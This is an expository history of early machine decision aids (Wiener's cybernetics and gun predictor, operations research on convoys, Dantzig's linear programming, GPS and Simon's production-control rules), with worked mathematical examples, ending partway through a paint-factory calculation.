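# Cybernetics and the General Problem Solver as early decision aids, and what their critics said

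## Where machine help with decisions came from

Cybernetics and the General Problem Solver (GPS) were two research programmes of the mid-twentieth century whose founders thought machines could help people decide. In 1948 Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave the name cybernetics to the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He worked on machines that predicted what would happen next and used the results to correct themselves. GPS was a computer program that Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon first developed in 1957. It searched for steps that would bring a situation closer to a goal, and kept its problem-solving method separate from facts about any one task. Managers, military planners and governments took an interest in both. Critics replied that a machine may pursue a purpose nobody intended, that nobody can write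 human judgement down as rules, and that people should keep some decisions for themselves however well a machine performs.

Cybernetics was a theory of organisms as well as a decision aid, and it applied the same account of control to a nervous system and a steering engine. GPS was also a theory of human thought: Laird and Rosenbloom's *In Pursuit of Mind* (1992), a survey of Newell's career, describes it as an attempt at both a general intelligent system and a theory of how people solve problems. The phrase "decision support" dates from the 1970s, so applying it to work of the 1940s and 1950s is hindsight. It fits some of that work badly, since Wiener's wartime project was meant to steer guns rather than advise gunners.

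### Counting ships

Cybernetics and the General Problem Solver both developed alongside operations research, which Morse and Kimball (1951) define in *Methods of Operations Research* as a scientific method of giving executives "a quantitative basis for decisions" about the operations they control. Morse and Kimball had both belonged to the US Navy's wartime operations research group. In Britain, the physicist Patrick Blackett argued for the use of operational research to senior Admiralty staff on 16 September 1941. In his notes for the talk, catalogued in the Royal Society's *Scientists at the Operational Level*, he argued that scientists could encourage "numerical thinking" and so help to avoid running the war by "gusts of emotion". The Admiralty made him its chief adviser on the subject that December. By August 1942, seven operational research sections were at work in Britain and the Middle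 East, the Minister of Supply told the House of Commons (Hansard, 1942).

Some of the work was very simple. On his first day at a field command, one analyst watched soldiers queue to clean their mess kits at two washing tubs and two rinsing tubs. Washing took about three times as long as rinsing, so he suggested using three tubs for washing and one for rinsing. On most days after that, no queue formed.

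Convoy size was a harder question. Merchant ships crossed the Atlantic in groups with naval escorts, and German submarines (U-boats) hunted them in packs. A bigger group looks like a bigger target, and the finding that big convoys were safer contradicted Royal Navy doctrine, as a book review from the Naval Submarine League points out. Morse and Kimball describe how the analysts sorted the records of pack attacks from 1941 and 1942. Write *n* for the number of U-boats in the pack and *c* for the number of escorts. Within the rough accuracy of the data, the number of merchant ships lost in an attack was proportional to *n/c*, and the number of U-boats lost was proportional to *n* × *c*. Dividing the second quantity by the first gives U-boats lost per merchant ship lost, which is proportional to *c*². The number of merchant ships in the convoy appears nowhere. Merging two convoys therefore doubles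 the escorts around the merged one, and on this formula quadruples the price the enemy pays for each ship, without anyone building a new vessel. (The formula breaks down for very small and very large numbers of escorts or U-boats.)

*Convoying and Escorting of Shipping*, a chapter of the US Navy's survey of the anti-submarine war, reached the same conclusion in a different way. It covered 114 convoys that crossed the western North Atlantic between July 1942 and March 1943. U-boats sank an average of about one ship per convoy, whether the convoy had 10 to 29 ships or 50 to 69. At that rate, 180 ships would lose about nine if they crossed in nine convoys of 20, but only about three if they crossed in three convoys of 60.

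The chapter also gives two reasons why losses should stay flat. A torpedo fired from the side crosses only three or four columns of ships, however many columns lie beyond. A large convoy is also not much easier to find. By the chapter's estimate, a submarine can detect 64 ships together from about four times as far away as it can detect one, but it has only one group to find instead of 64 separate ships, so contacts fall to a sixteenth.

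The analysts' conclusion depended on what they counted. Morse and Kimball remark that anyone who looked at ships lost per attack would have concluded that convoy size did not matter. The analysts saw the case for large convoys only when they measured losses as a share of all the ships that crossed.

According to the Navy chapter, the losses were too few for unquestionable statistical significance. A later check by Davies, in *Graph of the week*, found a correlation of only 13 per cent between convoy size and sinkings, which fits the wartime finding. Morse and Kimball also claimed that larger and better-escorted convoys made the North Atlantic unprofitable for the U-boats, but this effect is harder to isolate because aircraft mattered a great deal too. Among convoys in contact with U-boats in late 1942, the Navy chapter reports 0.60 ships torpedoed per day with air cover and 1.75 without.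 Large convoys probably helped a lot, but they were one cause among several.

Convoys also slowed deliveries, because ships had to wait for the others to assemble and then sail slowly. By the Navy chapter's estimate, convoyed ships in American coastal trade in June 1943 carried only 69 per cent of the cargo they could have carried alone. Assuming monthly losses at sea of 4 per cent in convoy and 20 per cent outside it, ships sailing alone would still have delivered more cargo in total for the first six or seven months. The better policy therefore depended on how long the war would last, which could not be calculated from data on sinkings.

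Morse and Kimball wrote that the operations research worker "does not and should not make the decision". Politics, morale and tradition enter into most executive choices, and weighing them against the figures is the executive's job. Blackett seems to have felt the weight of such decisions even as an adviser. According to the Naval Submarine League's review, before recommending larger convoys he asked himself which size he would want his own children to sail in.

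### Why computers mattered

Analysts could do this work with paper and desk calculators because they were comparing a handful of options. Planning for a whole air force involved far more. In *Reminiscences About the Origins of Linear Programming*, Dantzig (1981) gives the example of assigning 70 men to 70 jobs. The number of possible assignments is 70 × 69 × 68 and so on down to 1, which exceeds a 1 followed by 100 zeros and is too many for any computer ever to check. George Dantzig was mathematical adviser to the US Air Force comptroller, and in 1946 his colleagues challenged him to mechanise the planning of deployment, training and supply. He found that planners stated no explicit goal because they had no practical way to use one. Instead, they followed ground rules that people in charge had issued based on experience.

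In 1947 he replaced those rules with a goal that a procedure could work towards. The method, later called linear programming, chooses quantities *x*₁, *x*₂, … to make a total such as *p*₁*x*₁ + *p*₂*x*₂ + … as small as possible, while keeping other sums of the same kind within set limits. If the *p*s are prices, the total is a cost. His simplex method finds the answer without listing every possibility. It starts at one corner of the region that the limits allow, moves to a neighbouring corner with a lower total, and repeats this until no neighbouring corner has a lower total. According to INFORMS (2007), the professional society for operations research, the Air Force named his group Project SCOOP, for Scientific Computation of Optimum Programs, in October 1948.

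An early test was to find the cheapest diet that would keep a person adequately nourished for a year. The problem had 77 unknowns and 9 equations. *The Diet Problem* (Dantzig, 1990) reports that nine clerks with desk calculators needed about 120 person-days to solve it. In the early 1950s, by then at the RAND Corporation, a think tank in Santa Monica, Dantzig put a problem with more than 500 foods on an IBM 701 computer. He gives no running time, but he could revise the model and read out a new menu the next day. The computer made it practical to change the model and solve it again whenever he disliked the answer, whereas a calculation of this length by clerks was a project to undertake once.

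### One order of light bulbs

A small decision can define a few terms that recur from here on. Every Friday, a shopkeeper decides how many light bulbs to order.

An algorithm is a procedure stated exactly enough for a machine to carry out, such as "count the bulbs on the shelf, subtract that number from 100, and order the difference." Feedback means using the measured result of an action to correct the next one. If the shelf was empty by Wednesday, the shopkeeper raises the 100 to 120, and if it was still half full on Friday, she lowers it. A heuristic is a rule of thumb that shortens a search without guaranteeing a solution. If the shopkeeper sells 2,000 products and has one van, she cannot compare every possible load, so she considers only the twenty products that sold fastest and may miss a better load without knowing it.

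A machine can also follow a heuristic once somebody has written it out exactly, so the terms "algorithm" and "heuristic" overlap. The practical difference is that an algorithm comes with a guarantee that its answer is correct. The economist George Stigler used a heuristic on the diet problem and found a diet costing $39.93 a year at 1939 prices. The simplex method gave a diet costing $39.69, 24 cents less, with proof that nothing cheaper met the requirements.

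The objective is the quantity or condition a machine is set to achieve, and it may differ from what its users want. If the shopkeeper sets a program to minimise the money tied up in stock, the best order is no bulbs. Dantzig ran into this problem when his doctor told him to lose weight. He set the IBM 701 to find the most filling diet under 1,500 calories a day, and measured "filling" by the weight of a food minus its water. The first menu included 500 gallons of vinegar, because his data source wrongly listed vinegar as containing no water. He removed vinegar, and the next menu included 200 bouillon cubes a day. The nutritional requirements set no upper limit on salt because, as his doctor explained, most people had enough sense not to eat too much.

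Decision support is machine help that informs or recommends a choice that a person remains responsible for. For example, the shopkeeper's program prints a suggested order, and she signs it or crosses it out.

A machine can have any of three roles in such a decision. It can supply information, such as the fact that 40 bulbs remain; recommend an action, such as ordering 60 more; or act, by sending the order to the supplier itself. The arithmetic can be the same in all three cases, but in the first two a person decides what to do with the result. Only those two count as decision support. A recommendation can easily become an action in practice if a person agrees in advance to follow it. Dantzig, for example, told his wife, Anne, that he would eat whatever the computer listed. She instead read the menus, took the ideas she liked and put him on her own diet, on which he lost 22 pounds.

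### The people and who paid them

Wiener (1894–1964) spent most of his career at MIT. From late 1940 he worked there with the engineer Julian Bigelow on predicting the path of an aircraft so that anti-aircraft guns could hit it. The US government's wartime research committee funded the project. That work, and long conversations with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, led to his book *Cybernetics*.

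Newell (1927–1992) studied physics, spent a year in graduate mathematics at Princeton, then left for RAND, where he joined a group working on Air Force logistics. Most of what follows comes from *Allen Newell*, a memoir by his friend and collaborator Simon (1997), though Laird and Rosenbloom tell much the same story. A six-week visit to the Munitions Board in Washington convinced Newell that formal models were far from reality. In 1952 he and his RAND colleagues used Air Force money to build a full-scale replica of an air-defence warning station to study how its crew handled information and made decisions.

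Shaw, an actuary who had become a systems programmer at RAND, helped Newell to make a card-programmed calculator print simulated radar maps for the crew. This persuaded both men that computers could handle symbols as well as arithmetic. Simon (1916–2001), a political scientist at the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh who studied how organisations decide, joined the laboratory as a consultant and came to the same conclusion. Newell moved to Carnegie in 1955, still on RAND's payroll, while Shaw stayed in Santa Monica with RAND's computer, the Johnniac. Their first program, the Logic Theorist, proved its first theorem on 9 August 1956. GPS, best known for solving logic puzzles, followed a year later, and grew indirectly out of the laboratory's work observing how airmen decided whether to send up fighters.

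### Chronology, 1940–1976

- 1940: Wiener begins work on anti-aircraft prediction at MIT
- 1943: Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*
- 1947: Simon, *Administrative Behavior*; Dantzig's simplex method
- 1948: Wiener, *Cybernetics*
- 1950: Wiener, *The Human Use of Human Beings*
- 1951: Morse and Kimball, *Methods of Operations Research*
- 1954: Paul Meehl, *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*
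- 1956: the Logic Theorist
- 1957: Newell, Shaw and Simon begin GPS
- 1958: Simon and Newell, *Heuristic Problem Solving*
- 1959: Newell, Shaw and Simon, *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program*
- 1960: Wiener, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*; Simon, *The New Science of Management Decision*
- 1961: Jay Forrester, *Industrial Dynamics*
- 1964: Wiener, *God & Golem, Inc.*
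- 1965: Hubert Dreyfus, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*
- 1969: George Ernst and Newell, *GPS: A Case Study in Generality and Problem Solving*
- 1971: Anthony Gorry and Michael Scott Morton, *A Framework for Management Information Systems*; Project Cybersyn begins in Chile
- 1972: Newell and Simon, *Human Problem Solving*; Dreyfus, *What Computers Can't Do*
- 1973: Simon, *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*
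- 1976: Joseph Weizenbaum, *Computer Power and Human Reason*

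## How Wiener's predictor and the feedback loop worked

A heavy anti-aircraft shell of the early 1940s could take 20 seconds or more to reach its target. An aircraft flying at 300 miles an hour covers about 1.7 miles in 20 seconds, so gunners had to aim ahead of it. On 20 September 1940, during the German air raids on Britain, Wiener wrote to Vannevar Bush, who ran American war research, and offered his help (Peter Galison, *The Ontology of the Enemy*, 1994). The predictor that he and Bigelow went on to design was meant to estimate an aircraft's future position from its recent movements.

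The simplest forecast takes the aircraft's present position and adds its velocity multiplied by the shell's time of flight. Wiener's *Statistical Method of Prediction in Fire Control* (1942) explains why this can fail even when the pilot means to fly straight. No pilot can hold a perfectly straight course through moving air, and the crews and instruments that track the aircraft also make errors. The forecast magnifies those errors. Suppose the latest reading puts the aircraft 5 yards too far forward, and the machine works out the speed from the last second of movement. It will overestimate the speed by 5 yards a second, so its forecast for 20 seconds ahead will be 105 yards too far forward. Wiener assumed that a shell had to burst within 40 yards to destroy the aircraft.

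Wiener's first idea was an electrical circuit that would output, as nearly as possible, the signal it was going to receive later. He tried it on Bush's differential analyzer, a mechanical computer at MIT, using paths made of straight segments. Settings that predicted well along one segment overshot enormously when the path turned, and adding stages to the circuit made the overshoot grow exponentially. Wiener concluded that a predictor had to trade accuracy against stability. To find the best balance, he needed a numerical measure of how bad a forecast was.

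### Choosing the weights

Gunners wanted as many hits as possible, but the number of hits changes in whole numbers, which makes it awkward to optimise with calculus. Wiener instead looked for the predictor with the smallest mean squared error, which is the squared distance between the forecast and the true position, averaged over time.

Wiener knew that mean squared error had serious faults as a measure. Squaring gives great weight to large misses, although a shell that bursts 100 yards from an aircraft is about as useless as one that bursts a mile away. The committee that paid for the work added a note calling this claim somewhat too strong. Suppose one predictor misses by 30 yards nine times out of ten and by 500 yards the tenth time, while another always misses by 100 yards. The first has a mean squared error of 25,810 square yards and the second 10,000, so the second looks better. But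 if a shell can destroy an aircraft only within 40 yards, the first would score nine hits in ten shots and the second none. Wiener used the measure anyway because he had found no manageable way to treat the real problem directly.

The predictor itself is a weighted sum of past observations. Write *x*(*t*) for the latest observation of one coordinate, measured from its average, and *L* for the lead, meaning how many steps ahead to forecast. Then

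forecast of *x*(*t* + *L*) = *w*₀*x*(*t*) + *w*₁*x*(*t* − 1) + … + *w*ₙ*x*(*t* − *n*)

where *w*₀, *w*₁ and so on are the weights and *n* is the number of steps back that the machine can use. To choose the weights, Wiener needed the autocorrelation of the series, *r*(*m*), which is the average product of two values *m* steps apart. If the series tends to stay high once it is high, *r*(1) is large. If a value reveals nothing about the value ten steps later, *r*(10) is zero.

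The best weights satisfy a set of equations that mathematicians call the Wiener–Hopf equation, here in its version for separate observations:

*r*(*L* + *j*) = *w*₀*r*(*j*) + *w*₁*r*(*j* − 1) + … + *w*ₙ*r*(*j* − *n*), for every *j* from 0 to *n*

Each value of *j* picks out one past observation, *x*(*t* − *j*). The left side measures how closely that observation is related to the future value, and the right side how closely it is related to the forecast. (The sign of the lag doesn't matter, so *r*(−1) = *r*(1).) The two sides must match when the weights are the best ones. If the sides differed, the forecast error would still be correlated with that observation, and a small change to its weight would reduce the error.

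For a continuous record the sum becomes an integral, *r*(*L* + *τ*) = ∫ *h*(*s*) *r*(*τ* − *s*) d*s*, where *s* runs from zero to infinity and the equation holds for every *τ* ≥ 0. Both *τ* and *s* are times into the past, and *h*(*s*) is the weight on the observation made *s* seconds ago. Wiener acknowledged that the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov had worked out an essentially similar method somewhat earlier.

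### A case with two observations

Suppose a machine must forecast one step ahead from only the last two observations. The series has variance 1, so *r*(0) = 1, and its autocorrelations are *r*(1) = 0.8 and *r*(2) = 0.5. The equations are

*w*₀ + 0.8*w*₁ = 0.8

0.8*w*₀ + *w*₁ = 0.5

and their solution is *w*₀ ≈ 1.11 and *w*₁ ≈ −0.39. If the last two values were 1 and then 2, the forecast would be 2 × 1.11 − 1 × 0.39, or about 1.83.

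The older value has a negative weight, even though it is positively correlated with the future, because it is subtracted from the latest value to measure the latest change. The forecast equals 0.72 times the latest value plus 0.39 times that change. The first term pulls the latest value part of the way back towards the average, and the second allows for the series to keep moving in the same direction.

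The variance of the forecast error is 1 − 0.8*w*₀ − 0.5*w*₁, which is about 0.31. Repeating the last value gives an error variance of 0.40. Extending a straight line through the last two values, as a simple gun predictor would, gives 0.60. The straight line has the largest error because it continues each change in full, while changes in this series usually fade.

These weights are the best only for a series with these autocorrelations. If they change, the machine will keep using 1.11 and −0.39 until somebody recalculates the weights.

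### Two flights from Camp Davis

Before he and Wiener had any flight records, Bigelow built a laboratory substitute for a pilot. A guide light moved across a wall, and a person tried to make a second light follow it. The control gave the hand misleading sensations and set the second light's speed instead of its position. Bigelow made the task too hard to do accurately, which kept the statistics of the resulting track steady. According to Wiener, a circuit set with the autocorrelations of earlier runs predicted the track to a significant degree. Najafi and Galison (2003), in an interview also called *The Ontology of the Enemy*, say the project's success depended in part on the kind of enemy Wiener imagined in the cockpit. Someone struggling with a faulty control was one possible model for that enemy.

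At the end of summer 1942, the committee asked for evidence from real flights. The Army's Anti-Aircraft Board at Camp Davis in North Carolina supplied records of two flights, numbered 303 and 304. Wiener took positions from run 303 at one-second intervals and separated slow variations, which he attributed to the aircraft, from fast ones, which he attributed to the people tracking it. He then calculated how to weight about ten seconds of past data to forecast 20 seconds ahead.

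He compared the result with a much simpler method that he credited to Hendrik Bode of Bell Telephone Laboratories. It draws a line from a past position (the "memory point") through the present one and extends it. With a memory point ten seconds back and a lead of 20 seconds, the forecast is 3*x*(*t*) − 2*x*(*t* − 10). A 5-yard error in the latest reading shifts the forecast by 15 yards instead of 105, because the method measures speed over ten seconds rather than one. The method avoids much of the trouble with tracking errors and needs no autocorrelations.

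Nobody fired shells in these tests; a hit meant a forecast within 40 yards of the recorded position. On run 303, the statistical method was closer to the true position 67 per cent of the time, but it scored only 43 hits to the simple method's 41. Wiener thought this gain hardly justified building new apparatus. He then applied the weights from run 303 to run 304, because a predictor has to work on flights other than the one used to design it. On run 304, the simple method scored 53 hits and the statistical method 48.

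In January 1943 Wiener reported a second comparison, over about 165 seconds of each flight. This time he used the statistics of both flights to correct the sideways error of Bode's method.

| Method | Hits, run 303 | Hits, run 304 |
|---|---|---|
| Line from a fixed memory point | 6 | 35 |
| Line from a point 10 seconds back | 22 | 55 |
| Bode's method with statistical correction | 23 | 49 |

The moving memory point scored 77 hits in all and the statistical correction 72. Wiener could easily find weights that did slightly better on either flight alone, but none that did better on both. (He did not explain why the ten-second method scored 22 on run 303 in January after 41 in December.)

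The tests are weak evidence about statistical prediction in general. Forecasts made a second apart on the same flight share most of their data, so 165 of them amount to far fewer independent trials, and a gap of five hits could easily be due to chance. The crews had also tracked only angles and assumed a constant altitude, so any climb or dive appeared in the record as a false sideways movement. Wiener wrote that a proper design would need tens and probably hundreds of flights. The tests did show that his method had no advantage large enough to be clear from two flights, and the Army would have needed a large advantage to justify replacing its equipment in the middle of a war.

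Wiener advised against building the machine. He believed the main obstacle was that an aircraft might change course during the 20 seconds, which better mathematics could not prevent. Existing equipment was closer to the best achievable result than he had expected. His method would probably have done better at shorter ranges, but there the Army had rapid-firing guns whose visible tracer rounds let gunners correct their own aim, and nobody wanted to carry an elaborate instrument with a light gun. He recommended that engineers focus on making predictors simpler to use and quicker to produce, and left the study of more flights to the armed services' long-term research. The committee agreed that these applications had no practical importance, though it expected the general theory to be useful elsewhere.

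Bode's apparatus could let the operator choose the memory point during an engagement. Wiener thought this gave "too much freedom of judgement in practice" and recommended fixing the rule in advance, even though the rule he had tested most rigorously had predicted no better than a straight line.

### Correcting an error, and correcting it late

Nobody could correct a shell's path after it left the gun, so feedback was no use at that point. *The Things We Do*, a book about behaviour, traces feedback to the water clock of Ktesibios, an inventor in ancient Alexandria. He had to keep the water in a vessel at a constant level so that it would flow out steadily. A modern toilet cistern does much the same with a float and a valve. On a steam engine, two spinning balls swing outwards as the engine speeds up and partly close the steam valve, which slows the engine.

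All of these are examples of negative feedback, in which the correction opposes the error. Positive feedback amplifies a change, as when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker and the sound rises to a howl.

*Cybernetics* (Wiener, 1948), a magazine article with the same title as his book, uses the example of picking up a pencil. A person wills only to pick up the pencil, not to contract one muscle after another, and few people could name the muscles. At each stage, the movement reduces the amount by which the pencil is not yet picked up. A ship's steering engine reduces the error in the rudder's position in the same way.

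Wiener later claimed credit for bringing the whole theory of such self-correcting machines into communication engineering. In *Datum for its Own Annihilation*, a history of control engineering, Mindell (1996) disputes the scale of that claim. He argues that engineers were already working with ideas later called cybernetic, and that control and communication came together gradually in several laboratories.

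Feedback can make an error worse if the correction comes late. Let *x*(*t*) be the number of degrees by which a ship is off course, and suppose that at each step the steering removes *k* times the error it has measured. With up-to-date measurements, the rule is

*x*(*t* + 1) = *x*(*t*) − *k x*(*t*)

If the measurement is one step old, it becomes

*x*(*t* + 1) = *x*(*t*) − *k x*(*t* − 1)

The table uses *k* = 1.2 for both rules, a slight overcorrection, and starts the ship 10 degrees off course. For the delayed rule, the ship was also 10 degrees off course one step earlier.

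| Step | Error with no delay | Error with a one-step delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| 1 | −2.00 | −2.00 |
| 2 | 0.40 | −14.00 |
| 3 | −0.08 | −11.60 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 5.20 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 19.12 |
| 6 | 0.00 | 12.88 |
| 7 | 0.00 | −10.06 |
| 8 | 0.00 | −25.52 |

After one step, both ships have overshot their course by 2 degrees. The first then turns back by 2.4 degrees and is nearly on course. The second is still responding to the old reading of 10 degrees, so it turns another 12 degrees the wrong way. By the time it measures the 2-degree error, it is 14 degrees off course, and its swings grow by an average of about 10 per cent a step.

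Without a delay, any *k* between 0 and 2 eventually brings the ship back on course, but with a delay of one step, *k* has to be below 1. Gentler steering therefore solves the problem, though the ship returns more slowly. With *k* = 0.25 and the same delay, the error falls from 10 to 7.5, then 5, 3.1 and 1.9. To tell which values of *k* are safe, the helmsman has to know how old his information is, as well as knowing the ship and the size of the correction.

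A machine can also compensate for an old measurement by forecasting the present error from it and acting on the forecast. Wiener suggested something close to this for Bode's method. He wrote that a crude improvement would subtract the error observed now from the next forecast, which is negative feedback, and that a better one would subtract a statistical estimate of the coming error. He tested this second correction in January 1943.

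### A definition of purpose

Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that the wartime work also led to a philosophical paper. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) proposed to describe any object by its inputs and outputs, leaving aside how it works inside. They counted as behaviour any change in an object relative to its surroundings. Behaviour is active if the object supplies the energy for it. It is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed towards a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with something else. Behaviour is teleological if the object's remaining distance from the goal controls what the object does, a process called negative feedback.

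On these definitions, a clock has no purpose of its own. People build clocks for a purpose, but the hands are not moving towards any final condition. A target-seeking torpedo does have a purpose, because signals from the target steer it. Rosenblueth and colleagues were not quite consistent about whether purpose always requires feedback. They wrote that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to need it, but they also had a category for purposeful behaviour without it, such as a snake's strike at a frog, which is too fast for the snake's eyes to guide.

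They then ranked behaviour by how much prediction it involves. An amoeba follows whatever attracts it without predicting anything. A cat runs towards where the mouse will be, which takes one prediction. A person who throws a stone at a moving target has to predict the paths of both the target and the stone, and aiming an anti-aircraft gun requires the same two predictions for the aircraft and the shell.

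Philosophers had largely given up explaining things by their purposes because this seemed to require a cause that came after its effect. The hand's movement now would have to be explained by the glass reaching the mouth later. Feedback removes this difficulty because the error exists before the correction and causes it. Rosenblueth and colleagues supported the comparison between machines and animals with a medical case. A patient with damage to the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain, may look normal at rest, but when he lifts a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings more and more widely until the water spills. This closely resembles a machine that overshoots, and the researchers suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control feedback in voluntary movement.

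Richard Taylor, a philosopher at Brown University, objected in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950) that the definitions were too broad. Under them, he pointed out, an object standing still exhibits "behavior" if the things around it are moving. He also doubted that anyone could identify the goal of an inanimate object without tacitly bringing in human purposes. For example, a clockwork toy that runs across the floor and stops against a chair leg has supplied its own energy and ended in a definite relation to another object. An observer could therefore call the chair leg its goal, but could say the same of any other place where the toy happened to stop.

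Feedback does provide a test for cases like this one. If someone moves the chair, the toy will run straight past it, whereas a torpedo will turn if its target moves. This is a real difference between the two machines, but it doesn't settle whether the torpedo has a purpose or only moves as if it had one, which was the question Taylor cared about.

Rosenblueth and Wiener replied the same year in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, complaining that Taylor seemed to object to almost everything in their paper. In a passage quoted in *The Things We Do*, they asked what difference it would make if the car pursuing a man were steered by a mechanism instead of a driver. Taylor admitted that they had removed some of his difficulties and were right to rebuke him for not giving his own account of purpose. His account tied purpose to desire and belief. He used both terms broadly, so that a man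 whose chair collapses had believed it would hold him, even if he never thought about it. By that standard, a car with a driver differs from one steered by a mechanism even if they follow the same path, because only the driver wants to catch the man.

Both sides accepted that feedback steers things, and disagreed mostly about whether to call this "purpose". The 1943 definition is more useful to an engineer because it makes purpose something that can be measured and built. But Taylor was right that a mechanism's goal has to come from somewhere. The self-steering car will close in on whatever its sensors track, even if its owner intended a different target. By 1960 Wiener was publicly warning about this gap between what a machine pursues and what its owner intends.

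### What prediction and feedback need

A predictor and a feedback loop both need a measurable goal. A steersman can use the angle between the ship's heading and its course, and a gunner can use the distance between the shell and the aircraft, though even in gunnery Wiener had to use a substitute measure. Later designers tried to apply the same methods to factories and national economies, where a suitable measure is harder to find.

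A predictor also needs past statistics to hold in the future, and an opponent can deliberately prevent that. In its preface to Wiener's report, the committee noted that if gunners became deadly against aircraft flying straight, enemy pilots would stop flying straight. Wiener thought prediction useless against deliberate evasion at 10,000 feet or more, because the aircraft could turn too much before the shell arrived. The M-9, the Bell Laboratories gun director that the Army did use, assumed that its target kept a constant altitude, and Mindell writes that enemy bombers quickly learned to vary theirs.

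In June 1944 Germany began launching the V-1, a flying bomb, against London. With no pilot to take evasive action, it flew straight and level, as the M-9's calculations assumed. From 18 June to 17 July the automated guns shot down 343 V-1s, about 10 per cent of those launched. From then until the end of August they shot down 1,286, or 34 per cent. The improvement came after commanders moved the guns to the coast, where crews could fire without fear of hitting friendly fighters, and after engineers from MIT's Radiation Laboratory helped to tune the equipment. The guns also had radar and a new fuse, so we cannot tell from these figures how much the prediction contributed.

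The fuse helped meet the remaining requirement, data that arrives in time to be used. It was a miniature radar inside the shell that set off the explosion near the target, so the last decision, when to detonate, no longer depended on a 20-second-old forecast. On the ground, radar gave the crews more data than they could easily handle. A team of army officers and Bell Laboratories staff who visited the batteries that summer reported that the operators had too many sources of position data to choose between. Ivan Getting, an engineer at the Radiation Laboratory, wanted to take that choice away from them. He argued to the Navy in 1945 that human judgement "introduced wrong guesses" and that people reacted slowly. Mindell attributes much of the trouble to the fact that separate organisations designed the radar and the computer and left the crews to fit them together under fire.

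## Feedback used to run factories and a national economy

A factory manager deciding how much to make next month faces a version of the gunner's problem, because most of the orders he is producing for have not arrived yet. He can forecast them, as Wiener's predictor forecast an aircraft's position, or he can wait to see how his stock changes and then adjust production, as a ship's steering engine corrects after the fact. Simon (1952), in *On the Application of Servomechanism Theory in the Study of Production Control*, studied the second approach. A servomechanism is a machine that uses feedback to follow a command, such as a gun mount that turns to whatever angle its operator sets.

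In a factory that makes a single product, the manager's target stock serves as the command. The actual stock is the measurement, the gap between the two is the error, and customers' orders are the disturbance that keeps causing it. A decision rule turns the error into a rate of production. Simon used engineers' Laplace transforms, which convert equations about rates of change into algebra, to study whether such a system would be stable and where it would settle. He also constructed a measure of cost so that a manager could compare rules.

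Under a stable rule, stock can still settle at the wrong level. Suppose a factory aims to hold 1,200 units and each month makes half of whatever is missing. If customers order 500 units a month, production has to settle at 500, which happens only when 1,000 units are missing. Stock will stay at 200 for as long as orders continue at that rate. The manager can remove the gap by adding a forecast to the rule, so that the factory makes what it expects to sell plus half of whatever is missing. If the forecast is always 20 units too low, stock will settle 40 units below the target instead of 1,000.

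### What a month costs a paint factory

Simon's colleagues at the Carnegie Institute of Technology developed this combination of forecast and feedback into a working procedure. In 1949 the US Air Force's Project SCOOP and the federal Bureau of the Budget gave the institute's new business school a three-year grant to study planning within firms, according to Klein, in *The Cold War Hot House for Modeling Strategies*. The Office of Naval Research also funded the work. These clients wanted a rule that a middle manager could set up with a few hours' work on a desk calculator, and that somebody with no mathematical training could recalculate once a month in five minutes.

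In *A Linear Decision Rule for Production and Employment Scheduling*, Holt, Modigliani and Simon (1955) presented the linear decision rule, which they worked out with the help of a manufacturing company. John Muth helped them derive it. The company's factory made paint, and each month its managers had to choose how much to produce and how many people to employ. If they matched production to orders every month, they would constantly be hiring and laying off workers, but if they kept the workforce constant, they would have to pay for large stocks.

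Gelders, in *A Tutorial on Production Models*, sets out the team's cost function term by term. With the published figures for the paint factory filled in, the cost of month *t* in dollars is

*C*ₜ = 340*W*ₜ + 64.3(*W*ₜ − *W*ₜ₋₁)² + 0.20(*P*ₜ − 5.67*W*ₜ)² + 51.2*P*ₜ − 281*W*ₜ + 0.0825(*I*ₜ − 320)²

where *W* is the number of workers, *P* the units produced, and *I* the stock at the end of the month minus any orders still waiting. The first term is ordinary pay, at $340 a worker. The second is the cost of hiring or laying people off. The next three together approximate overtime, since a worker makes about 5.67 units in normal hours. The last is the cost of holding a stock above or below 320 units.

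The squared terms make large changes disproportionately expensive. Hiring five people costs about $1,600, while hiring ten costs $6,430. They also make laying off ten people cost exactly as much as hiring ten, and having 100 units too few cost as much as having 100 too many. Neither equality is likely to be quite true. If output is low enough, the overtime terms give a negative cost. With 85 workers and 400 units they come to about −$2,060, as though the company earned money by not working overtime. The function is reasonably accurate only near the factory's usual range.

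The team accepted these faults because squares make the problem easy to solve. To find the cheapest plan, a mathematician differentiates the total cost and sets the result to zero. The derivative of a square is a straight line, so this gives a set of linear equations, whose solution is a rule that only multiplies and adds. Simon also proved that if costs are quadratic, the manager needs only the average forecast for each month and can ignore how widely actual orders might scatter around it.

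### One month's production

The published rules for the paint factory are

*P*ₜ = weighted forecasts + 0.993*W*ₜ₋₁ − 0.464*I*ₜ₋₁ + 153

*W*ₜ = weighted forecasts + 0.743*W*ₜ₋₁ − 0.010*I*ₜ₋₁ + 2.09

with a separate set of weights for each rule:

| Orders forecast for | Weight for production | Weight for workforce |
|---|---|---|
| This month | 0.463 | 0.0101 |
| 1 month ahead | 0.234 | 0.0088 |
| 2 months ahead | 0.111 | 0.0071 |
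| 3 months ahead | 0.046 | 0.0054 |
| 4 months ahead | 0.013 | 0.0042 |
| 5 months ahead | −0.002 | 0.0031 |
| 6 months ahead | −0.008 | 0.0023 |
| 7 months ahead | −0.010 | 0.0016 |
| 8 months ahead | −0.009 | 0.0012 |
| 9 months ahead | −0.008 | 0.0009 |
| 10 months ahead | −0.007 | 0.0006 |
| 11 months ahead | −0.005 | 0.0005 |

Suppose the factory starts the month with 85 workers and 280 units in stock. It expects orders for 520 units this month, 500 next month and 480 in each of the ten months after that. The weighted forecasts for production are 240.8 for this month (0.463 × 520), 117.0 for next month (0.234 × 500) and 58.1 for the remaining ten months, which add up to 415.8. The next step is to add 84.4 for the workforce and the constant 153, then subtract 129.9 for the stock. The factory should therefore make about 523 units.

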